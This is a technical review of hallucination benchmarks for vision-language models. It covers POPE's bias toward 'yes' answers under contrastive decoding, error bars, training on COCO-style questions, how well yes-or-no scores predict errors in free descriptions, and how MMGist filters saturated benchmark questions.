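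The results on MME are similar. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered the perception score from 1475.1 to 1389.9 and the cognition score from 349.6 to 294.6. With sampling, VCD raised the perception score by about 80 points, but the rule alone raised it by 110.

### The case for contrastive decoding

*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) introduces a method that beat both VCD and ordinary decoding on POPE with three models. The tests used sampling and the plausibility rule with β at 0.1. The results were averaged over five runs, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove the advantage that the rule gives.

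*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) introduces a different kind of method and evaluates it better, comparing it with greedy decoding and reporting how unbalanced the answers are. With LLaVA-1.5, the method had the highest accuracy and the most balanced answers in every setting on A-OKVQA and GQA images. An improvement in both is harder to explain as the model just answering "yes" more often.

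A push towards "yes" can also be useful. VCD reduced the share of objects that LLaVA-1.5 missed in the random version from 24% to 15%, and someone searching old photographs for a lost bag might accept more false alarms in exchange. But a developer can get this effect far more simply. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, added the same constant to the "yes" side of every question, whatever the image. The best constant gave LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 86.9% over POPE's 9,000 questions, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose the constant on the same questions they scored, which inflates its accuracy, but only slightly, because a single constant can't overfit much to 9,000 questions.

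Bendre and colleagues also looked at the 257 absent objects that the model had wrongly said were present. VCD pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes". Its push was almost as strong when the object was missing as when it was there. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether the object was present, but the contrast made almost no use of this information.

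The closest thing to a reply comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *CONCOR*. They accept that POPE scores can reward a bias towards "yes", but they don't think all contrastive methods are alike. AvisC, a newer method, weakens the model by keeping only the visual tokens that draw unusually strong attention. In their tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 9,000 questions, AvisC did better than ordinary sampling on both present and absent objects. The last row of the table is the greedy result from Bendre and colleagues.

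| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| Sampling with SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Sampling with AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Greedy decoding beats AvisC on both rates, so this comparison doesn't show that AvisC helps on POPE. A fair test would combine AvisC with greedy decoding.

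Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from their own test, in which a model is shown COCO images, 2,000 in all, and must choose which of five objects is visible, so a habit of saying "yes" can't help. They compared the raw scores of the options before the model picked one, which also rules out any effect of sampling. AvisC favoured the real object over the absent ones in 98.3% of the questions and VCD in only 41.6%, so AvisC's corrections seem to carry information about the picture. But the benefit did not extend to free descriptions. On AMBER, 48.0% of the descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC and 46.4% without it, while SID, which came second in the five-option test, reduced the share to 39.0%.

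### How much of a difference is chance?

Any set of questions is a sample from the many that researchers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 85% on 3,000 questions has a standard error of 0.65 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points either way. The interval for the difference between two such models, treating their scores as independent, extends 1.8 points either way.

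POPE's questions aren't independent, though, because there are six for each image, and a blurred or crowded photograph can cause several wrong answers. If ρ is the correlation between the results for two questions about the same image, Miller's formula for grouped questions multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 5ρ). A ρ of 0.1 would raise it from 0.65 to 0.80 points, and a ρ of 1 would raise it to 1.6 points, the same as if POPE had 500 independent questions instead of 3,000. Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The increase for POPE is probably closer to RACE-H's, since POPE has only six short questions per image. Bendre and colleagues accounted for the grouping by resampling whole images when they calculated their confidence intervals.

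Averaging POPE's three versions adds little precision because they share their "yes" questions. For a model with a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, treating all 9,000 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.37 points. Counting each "yes" question only once gives about 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.62 for a single version.

Comparing two models question by question is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard questions. Only the questions on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, then

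difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

VCD raised accuracy in the random version from 87.1% to 88.6%. If these scores came from separate experiments, the 1.5-point difference would have a standard error of 0.84 points and could easily be chance. But the rates above imply that VCD corrected about 130 answers and spoiled about 86, if it only changed "no" to "yes". The standard error is then 0.49 points, a third of the gain. Yin and colleagues found a few changes in the other direction, which would raise the standard error slightly. The gain in score is therefore probably real, but it came with more hallucinations, and a significance test can't distinguish better perception from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

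At 85% accuracy, an MME subtask with 20 images and 40 questions has a standard error of 5.6 points, almost nine times as large as for 3,000 POPE questions. MME's score is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+. If such a model's mistakes fell at random, its score would average 157 out of 200, with a standard error of about 15.5. Two such models' scores would have to differ by about 43 points to rule out chance. The 105-point gap between MiniCPM-V 2.6 and RBDash v1.2 on text translation is large enough, but many smaller gaps on MME's leaderboard are not.

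Few benchmark reports include any of this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, says that most evaluation results lack error bars. Published standard errors can also be misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

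### Practice on the same material

Many vision-language models, including the first LLaVA, have trained on COCO images. Anyone with COCO's labels can easily generate thousands of questions like POPE's.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) did this openly in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*. They made about 160,000 yes-or-no questions from COCO's 2014 images, two of each kind per image. To test an additional training signal, the logit lens loss, they trained two models on these questions both with and without it. The loss rewards a model when the visual tokens covering a cat are closely associated with the word "cat". The table shows accuracy on POPE's popular version.

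| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| POPE-style questions | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| POPE-style questions and logit lens loss | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| Descriptions of objects in COCO images | not reported | 86.3% |
| The same descriptions and logit lens loss | not reported | 87.9% |

Ordinary training on POPE-style questions raised both models' scores by almost four points. Ordinary training on a different task with COCO images, finding an object from a description, lowered Qwen's score by half a point. So practice with the question format, and with COCO's labels in that format, mattered more than the images. The logit lens loss seems to have a separate benefit, since it added 1.6 points even after training on the description task, though it added 3.4 after training on POPE-style questions.

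Qwen's best score, 93.9%, is almost equal to the 94.1% that a perfect observer could reach on the popular version by agreeing with the key on nearly every ambiguous question. The model more likely learned COCO's labelling habits, such as when a table counts as a dining table, and perhaps some of its typical mistakes. The training questions were also half "yes" and half "no", which would correct a tendency to say "no" too often, much like the constant that Bendre and colleagues added. The paper doesn't mention leaving POPE's own 500 images out of the training set. Even without them, the model would have been trained on the same 80 objects, the same labels and the same kind of question.

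Other tests suggest that the improvement extends only partly beyond POPE. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki asked the models trained on object descriptions to point to objects in PixMo-Points, which has no known overlap with COCO. Adding the logit lens loss reduced LLaVA's median error from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels and Qwen's from 7.1 to 6.3, so the models got better at locating things. On GQA's open questions, however, LLaVA gained 0.1 points and Qwen 0.3.

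Familiar images alone don't guarantee a high score. Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 their five-option questions about 200 images from each of three collections. It got 65.6% right on COCO, 68.4% on Open Images and 54.6% on Objects365. That is too few images to distinguish the first two scores, and Objects365 may be harder. A developer who wants to know whether training has improved a model's perception could ask POPE's questions about new photographs, labelled by people who didn't help make COCO.

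## Do yes-or-no answers predict what a model writes in its own words?

Yes-or-no answers can identify models that are very bad at recognising objects, but they do not reliably predict which of two similar models will invent more objects in a description. Some training methods cut the share of descriptions with an invented object by about a quarter but leave POPE scores almost unchanged.

### Checking for an object and choosing to mention one

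A POPE question such as "Is there a clock in the image?" requires the model to check for only one object. To describe the same picture, the model has to select what to mention, and everything it has already written affects what comes next. Either task can produce errors that the other doesn't.

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of errors that appear only in a yes-or-no answer or only in a description. LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a man hanging clothes on the back of a car without mentioning a traffic light, but when asked whether there was one, it said yes and added that the man was near it. The question had suggested an object that wasn't there. In the other example, a model correctly answered that a picture of a banana display contained no apples or oranges, but its description put apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right. This error probably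 came from the language prior, since fruit shops usually sell apples and oranges.

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none. The researchers collected the invented objects in a model's captions and asked the same model a POPE-style question about each one. They removed the objects that the model then said were absent and calculated CHAIR again. They conclude that models are more accurate when they check an object than when they write freely. But this check covered only objects known to be absent, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have scored perfectly.

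The length of a description also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *AMBER* that most invented objects in four models' descriptions appeared in the middle and later parts. They suggest that early errors lead to further ones. Alternatively, models may mention the most obvious objects first and identify the rest less reliably, even without earlier errors.

### Fewer errors by saying less

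CHAIR, here the share of mentioned objects that are invented, ignores what a description leaves out, so AMBER also measures coverage:

Cover = objects mentioned that are in the picture / all objects in the picture

A third measure, Hal, is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, like CHAIR-S.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman, a table, a laptop, a cup, a dog, a chair, a window and a lamp. Two models describe it:

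- Caption A: "A woman is using a laptop at a table."
- Caption B: "A woman sits on a chair at a table with a laptop, a cup and a phone. A dog is lying under the window."

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 3 | 8 |
| Of these, in the picture | 3 | 7 |
| CHAIR | 0% | 12.5% |
| Cover | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| F0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |

Caption A wins on CHAIR because caption B invents a phone, but caption B covers more than twice as much of the picture. The last row shows the main score in THRONE, which combines precision (1 − CHAIR) with recall (here the same as Cover) and gives more weight to precision:

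F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Hal penalizes long descriptions even more than CHAIR does. If each mentioned object independently has a 5% chance of being false, a description with 5 objects has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 10 has a 40% chance. This probably explains why GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested but a higher Hal than Qwen-VL, whose descriptions covered much less of what was in the images.

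*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off with a method called REVERSE, which trains models to mark phrases that are probably false. When the probability of such a mark passes a set threshold, the model goes back and rewrites the phrase. A lower threshold makes the model more cautious. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's descriptions.

| Setting | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
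|---|---|---|---|
| Without REVERSE | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 6.0% | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 4.0% | 26.9% | 10.2% |

The first threshold improved the descriptions, which had fewer errors and covered slightly more objects. The second nearly halved CHAIR, but the model left out almost three quarters of the objects. Someone who relies on descriptions because they can't see the picture might well prefer the original model.

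### Do the two tests rank models in the same order?

AMBER is useful for this question because it tests both models' descriptions and their yes-or-no answers on the same 1,004 pictures. The pictures come from a part of COCO without public labels and from a free photo site, and the annotations cover 337 kinds of object. Annotators listed absent objects that a model might well hallucinate, and AMBER includes direct questions about them. The last column of the table shows how often each model correctly answered no to these questions.

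| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 57.2% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6% | 52.0% | 80.4% |
| LLaVA | 11.5% | 51.0% | 4.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 50.1% | 9.4% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They agree mostly on the top and bottom models. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL are the best two on both measures, and the same three models are at the bottom of both. Among the four in the middle, CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5 included fewer absent objects in their descriptions than InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, but answered yes more often when asked about absent objects. The first LLaVA answered yes for over 95% of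 the absent objects, yet only 11.5% of the objects in its descriptions were false, a smaller share than for MiniGPT-4.

Wang and colleagues also compared versions of the same model. The larger MiniGPT-4 did slightly worse on descriptions than the smaller one and slightly better on questions, while the opposite was true of LLaVA-1.5. A later training stage improved MiniGPT-v2's descriptions, lowering its CHAIR from 35.0% to 32.8%, but worsened its answers to questions, lowering its F1 from 16.6 to 10.8. Most of these differences are small, but in all three comparisons the version that did better on descriptions did worse on questions.

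Kaul and colleagues found a much weaker relation. They had 11 models, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters, describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. Three text-only language models then read each description and judged whether it implied that each of COCO's 80 objects was in the picture. Each judge answered three versions of the question, and a judgement counted only if all nine answers agreed. Unlike CHAIR's word matching, this method, called THRONE, can recognise that "an inviting sight for shoppers" doesn't mean there are people in the picture. Kaul and colleagues checked both methods against human judgements and estimate an error rate of 4.3% for THRONE and 8.8% for CHAIR.

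The Spearman correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, which is weakly positive, although THRONE's abstract describes the two kinds of hallucination as often anti-correlated. With only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.7. The interval for AMBER's correlation of 0.80, based on nine models, runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, so both results are compatible with a moderate correlation. AMBER's models also differ more in quality, which makes agreement more likely.

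The claim of a conflict rests mainly on three pairs of models in which the newer one generally did better on POPE but worse on THRONE. The table gives the models' F0.5 scores on COCO and on Objects365, a second dataset that Kaul and colleagues used because these models had not trained on it.

| Older and newer model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 → v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
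| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Only LLaVA-1.5 did clearly worse than its predecessor on THRONE, and only on COCO images, even though its POPE F1 was higher (86.1, compared with 73.0 for LLaVA-1.3). Kaul and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between THRONE scores on COCO and Objects365 after leaving out one outlier, which appears to be LLaVA-1.5. It came ninth on COCO and second on Objects365, so the most striking conflict between POPE and descriptions didn't recur on Objects365 images.

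Kaul and colleagues also argue that POPE severely underestimates hallucination because it asks about so few absent objects. When they asked about all 80 objects for every picture, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%. But precision depends on the share of questions about absent objects, which is half in POPE and about 96% in the full test. If a picture contains 3.5 of the 80 objects on average, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed about 3% of the absent objects in the full test, compared with 20% in POPE. Most absent objects, such as a zebra in a kitchen, are easy to rule out, but 3% of about 76 absent objects is still about two false confirmations per picture.

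In offline POPE, a variant described in *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the model describes the picture and a program then looks for POPE's objects in the description. LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 79.1% and a precision of 92.0%, which implies that it mentioned about 64% of the present objects and 6% of the absent ones. When Bendre and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 directly, it said yes to 77% of the present objects and 6% of the absent ones. The error rates on absent objects are similar, but the model may have got different objects wrong in the two tests. Offline POPE counts any object the description omits as a "no", so its accuracy partly measures how much the description covers.

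### Does a method that improves one improve the other?

Rankings mix models that differ in many ways. Training the same model with and without one change gives clearer evidence.

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether grounding, or training a model to link words to places in a picture, reduces hallucination. Earlier work had suggested that it does, but mostly on the basis of yes-or-no questions. The two grounding tasks were finding the region that matches a phrase and writing captions with coordinates for each object. They trained models built on three language models (Vicuna, Llama-3 and Phi-3) and held everything except the grounding data constant.

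The models learned to locate objects. For the Vicuna model, adding the captioning task to the first task raised the share of correctly placed boxes from 62% to 74% on one test. But hallucination did not fall consistently, either on POPE or in the captions. With both grounding tasks, the Vicuna model's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 81.4% to 82.4%, while the share of invented objects stayed at about 3.7% in its COCO captions and went from 12.4% to 12.6% on Objects365.

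POPE and captions led to the same overall conclusion, but individual POPE scores changed much more. For the Llama-3 model, training on the first task lowered accuracy on random questions about Objects365 pictures from 83.1% to 76.1% and raised it on adversarial questions from 65.6% to 71.7%. A greater tendency to answer "no" would explain both changes. The model would more often deny objects that are in the picture on both types of question, but it would avoid more false "yes" answers on adversarial questions than on random ones. In captions of Objects365 pictures, the share of invented objects fell by less than two points.

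Asking the grounded models to add coordinates as they wrote reduced invented objects on Objects365 by up to 2.4 points, but coverage fell by 2 to 4 points. One model drew a box around a woman who was not in the picture. Geigle and colleagues note that their training was smaller than usual, so grounding might help more at a larger scale. The captions in this comparison averaged only about ten words, so errors had little chance to build up.

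The two tests' results differed more clearly when Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering. With this training, and the same listing step at test time, its precision in descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.1% and its recall from 56.4% to 77.0%, while its POPE F1 rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. Its false-alarm rate on POPE, calculated from POPE's precision and recall, fell from about 20% to 10%. But the model also missed more of the objects that were present, so F1 reflected little of this improvement.

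Wu and colleagues give results for several methods on the same model, LLaVA-1.5. EOS discourages overlong descriptions. HALVA and HA-DPO are two other methods that involve extra training.

| Method | COCO descriptions with an invented object | F1 on POPE | F1 on AMBER's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 85.9 | 74.7 |
| EOS | 40.2% | 86.0 | 75.6 |
| HALVA | 41.4% | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| HA-DPO | 38.2% | 86.9 | 78.1 |
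| REVERSE | 37.0% | 85.9 | 74.2 |

A researcher who tested only with POPE would probably conclude that EOS and REVERSE had no effect and that HALVA was slightly harmful. POPE's and AMBER's yes-or-no questions also give conflicting results for HALVA. The right answer to all of AMBER's questions about whether an object is present is "no", and AMBER's F1 measures how well a model gives correct "no" answers. A model that answers "no" more often can therefore gain on AMBER and lose on POPE, whose F1 counts correct "yes" answers.

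The REVERSE row needs careful reading because Wu and colleagues used different thresholds, 0.5 for the questions and 0.003 for the descriptions. They also point out that going back to rewrite a phrase can't help much when the whole answer is one word.

The pattern is similar for Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that they retrained on some of LLaVA's data. REVERSE reduced the share of COCO descriptions with an invented object from 45.8% to 39.4%, while POPE F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.5. Another method, DoLA, lowered POPE F1 to 78.8 but raised that share by only 1.8 points. In 2026, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the method that scored best on their five-option object test slightly increased hallucination in descriptions of AMBER's images. None of these comparisons includes the leading models of 2026, and the relationship between POPE answers and descriptions may differ for them.

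### Measuring the benchmarks themselves

Yan and colleagues borrowed four checks from psychological testing and applied them to hallucination benchmarks:

- Test-retest reliability is the correlation between models' scores in two runs with different random seeds.
- Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between scores on the original prompts and on reworded ones.
- Content validity is the share of sampled items that have a correct answer key and test what they are supposed to test.
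- Criterion validity is the correlation between automatic scores and people's judgements of the models' replies.

The correlations are Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
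| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free answers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

POPE's content validity was 0.84, so about one question in six had a problem. That share is close to what *RePOPE* found when it rechecked the whole answer key.

Scores for free-form answers change least when the questions are reworded. In MMHal and GAVIE, though, a language model marks these answers, and its marks vary from run to run. The description tests agree less with human judgement than the yes-or-no tests do, partly because they count only invented objects, while people also notice wrong colours, numbers and positions.

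Yan and colleagues measured each benchmark's criterion validity by having people mark the same replies that the benchmark had already marked. For POPE, these people mostly judged whether a "yes" or "no" was right, so its high criterion validity shows that its automatic marking works. It doesn't show whether POPE scores predict errors in descriptions. In psychology, a criterion is usually an outcome outside the test, such as later grades for a school entrance exam. The equivalent here would be to have people count the errors in models' descriptions and compare those counts with POPE scores. This would require more than the nine model families that Yan and colleagues tested.

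The HQH benchmark offers some evidence on this question. It has 4,000 questions that models answer in their own words. GPT-4o marks the main answer and separately counts any other false claims.

| Model | Wrong main answers | Other false claims per reply | Replies with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |

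GLM-4V got the main answer right more often than Qwen-VL, but more of its replies contained a hallucination because it added false details. A test that marks only the main answer would rank GLM-4V above Qwen-VL, which is the wrong order for a user who reads the whole reply.

### When can POPE stand in for a test of descriptions?

POPE is a reasonable substitute for checking what models write when the models differ widely and a rough ordering is enough. A developer with 20 early versions of a model could use it to discard the worst, but should look at the false-alarm rate as well as F1. POPE is most suitable for this when the text is short captions of everyday scenes, because COCO's 80 object categories cover much of what a model is likely to mention.

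Researchers shouldn't use POPE to choose between two models with similar scores or to show whether a new method reduces hallucination in descriptions. They should instead test descriptions directly and report coverage along with errors. This need not take much more work, because offline POPE and CHAIR can use the same COCO labels as POPE. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses captions instead of yes-or-no questions, partly because its researchers think captions provide the clearest correct answers.

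## Do these suites still separate current models, and what does a total hide?

MME still separates small models from larger ones, but POPE hardly does. Developers now report scores mostly on harder benchmarks, although many of those also contain questions that are too easy, guessable or faulty. Even a total score that ranks models reliably can hide large differences in what they are good at.

### MME and POPE scores since 2025

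*InternVL3.5* (2025), a developer's report on a family of open models, gives MME and POPE scores for many models of the time. The table also includes HallusionBench, the suite with edited images. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | MME (of 2,800) | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 1934 | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 2221 | 89.6 | 42.5 |
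| InternVL3-8B | 2415 | 91.1 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 2478 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 1910 | 86.8 | 41.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2123 | 87.2 | 48.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2381 | 88.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2347 | 86.4 | 52.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2446 | 87.1 | 63.2 |

The smallest InternVL3 model does as well on POPE as one 14 times its size, but size clearly matters on the other two tests. *InternVL3* (2025), the report on the earlier generation, gives a HallusionBench score of 59.1 for the largest model, which has 78 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues describe large gains from bigger language models as common in broad suites such as MMBench, so POPE's flat scores are unusual.

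Errors in POPE's answer key probably explain much of this. Given the error rates reported in *RePOPE*, a perfect observer who agreed with the key on half of the ambiguous questions would average an F1 of about 89. All the InternVL3 models are already at that level.

POPE separates the InternVL3 family from the other 11 models in the comparison. All five InternVL3 models scored at least 89.6, and none of the others scored above 88.9. The InternVL3 training data may have included more material that resembles POPE. Better vision is an unlikely explanation, because InternVL3-1B beat GLM-4.1V-9B by 3.6 points on POPE but trailed it by 22 on HallusionBench.

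The newer InternVL3.5 also scores lower than InternVL3 on both suites, by 2 to 4 points on POPE and 24 to 98 points on MME across the three sizes in the table. Yet the 8B model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 44.3 to 60.3, so MME and POPE alone would wrongly suggest that the model had got slightly worse.

MME has more room for improvement. InternVL3-14B's score is about 82% of the way from chance to perfect. But a one-billion-parameter model now matches GPT-4V's 2023 total of 1926.6, which included zero points on the celebrity questions.

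Researchers still use both suites to test new methods. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) reports MME's total and POPE's average accuracy and F1. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares methods on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, using only MME's subtasks on existence, count, position and colour. Ordinary decoding scored 565 out of 800 and the DAMO method scored 653, so a model this old still has room to improve. On existence, though, DAMO scored 195 out of 200, which means it got one wrong answer out of 60 questions.

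### What developers report instead

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* covers one of the strongest open families of 2025. Its main lists of image benchmarks include neither MME nor POPE.

| Purpose | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General questions | MMBench, RealWorldQA, MMStar, SimpleVQA |
| Reasoning and mathematics | MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista, MathVision, ZeroBench and others |
| Hallucination and complex instructions | HallusionBench, MM-MT-Bench, MIA-Bench |
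| Text and documents | CC-OCR, OmniDocBench, OCRBench and others |

The Qwen team took some scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from published technical reports, including the scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. These two benchmarks have become a common standard for comparing leading models.

With extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 78.4% on MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen3-VL model 69.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 64.8%. The same four models scored between 2% and 4% on ZeroBench, a benchmark designed to be nearly impossible, which is too hard to separate them well.

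### How MMGist filters 18 benchmarks

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked how many questions in such benchmarks are still useful. It pooled 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, HallusionBench and ZeroBench but not MME or POPE, and then applied three filters.

1. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. Yuan and colleagues removed a yes-or-no question if more than 80% of the answers were right, and any other question if more than 50% were.
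2. Twelve models, from small to leading ones, answered the remaining questions eight times with the image. A question counted as saturated, and was out, if their average accuracy was above 90%.
3. Five rules flagged possible faults, such as a question that no model got right or one where most models agreed on an answer different from the key. Five models then judged each flagged question in two rounds, and people reviewed the ones that at least three models called faulty.

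| Filter | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 23,250 |
| Answerable from text | 9,465 (40.7%) | 13,785 |
| Saturated | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

The saturation filter removed fairly few questions only because it came second. In the whole pool, 49.7% of the questions were saturated, so about 70% of those the first filter removed were saturated too. ZeroBench kept 96% of its questions, but MMMU kept only 15.7%. In CountBench, a counting test, the saturation filter removed 74% of the questions that the first filter had left.

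The text filter accounts for lucky guesses better than B-Clean does, but not completely. If all 40 answers to a four-option question were independent guesses, more than half would be right less than 0.1% of the time. But models tend to repeat their answers. If each of the five models always repeated its first guess, at least three would be right by luck on about 10% of such questions.

The third filter depends most on judgement. Its rules flagged 5,477 questions, over 60% of those left at that point, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers might have removed different ones. They found faults in 28% of the 695 questions that all twelve models always got wrong, so most of these questions seem to be hard rather than faulty.

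### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on the full pool and on the 7,262 questions that remained. The average score fell by 20.3 points, or about a third, from 62.0 to 41.7, although the paper's introduction gives the drop as 20.3%. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and 21 models moved by at most one place.

Easy questions raise every model's score, so they may not change the ranking much. Filtering lowered scores unevenly, by 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but most models were far enough apart to keep their places. Among the exceptions, GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

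A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the remaining questions make up 31% of the original pool and the two scores are therefore partly based on the same answers. The models also range widely in ability, from Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model that scored 24.0 after filtering, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 65.2. Almost any reasonable set of questions would put those two in the right order. *DatBench* calls rank correlation a low bar for this reason. In its tests, even random subsets soon reproduced the ranking, because the models fell into distinct tiers.

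The published scores make it possible to check models that were close together. The 27 models form 351 pairs.

| Gap in the full pool | Pairs | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5 points | 45 | 12 (27%) |
| 2.5 points or more | 306 | 3 (1%) |

So filtering changed the order of more than a quarter of the close pairs. This fits the results of B-Clean, which compared only three models and found that two of them swapped places on two of its three benchmarks. A ranking looks stable when it covers many models of very different quality, but someone choosing between two similar models could easily get a different answer after filtering.

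Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average). This measure rises when the average falls, even if the gaps between models stay the same. The drop in the average from 62.0 to 41.7 would alone raise it by 49%. The rest of the increase corresponds to gaps that are about 20% wider, which matches the growth in the gap between the top five and bottom five models, from 26.9 to 32.3 points. The wider gaps are still useful, since a random set of 7,262 questions would take as much compute to run and have narrower gaps.

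*DatBench* achieved a larger spread of scores by selecting questions that strong models usually get right and weak ones usually get wrong. On general questions, the scores of 27 small models ranged from 65% to 80% before the selection and from 10% to 65% after it. Some of that spread comes from the selection itself, because it was based partly on the same models' results.

### Similar totals, different skills

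MMGist groups its questions into seven skills. The table shows two pairs of models with similar totals.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 37.1 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 41.5 |
| Expert knowledge | 32.7 | 54.9 | 60.9 | 54.1 |
| Visual logic | 26.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Visual perception | 57.6 | 51.2 | 58.5 | 62.4 |
| Diagrams and text | 65.5 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 73.4 |
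| Spatial understanding | 73.5 | 58.2 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| Medical | 35.0 | 37.5 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| Average over skills | 46.8 | 47.2 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Average over questions | 44.0 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 51.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are less than half a point apart when every skill counts equally. But Claude scores 22 points higher on expert knowledge, and Qwen scores 15 points higher on spatial understanding. For the shopper who wants a list of cheap groceries, perception, reading and spatial understanding matter most, and Qwen averages 65.5 on those three and Claude averages 56.9. A student with a photographed biology exam would probably do better with Claude.

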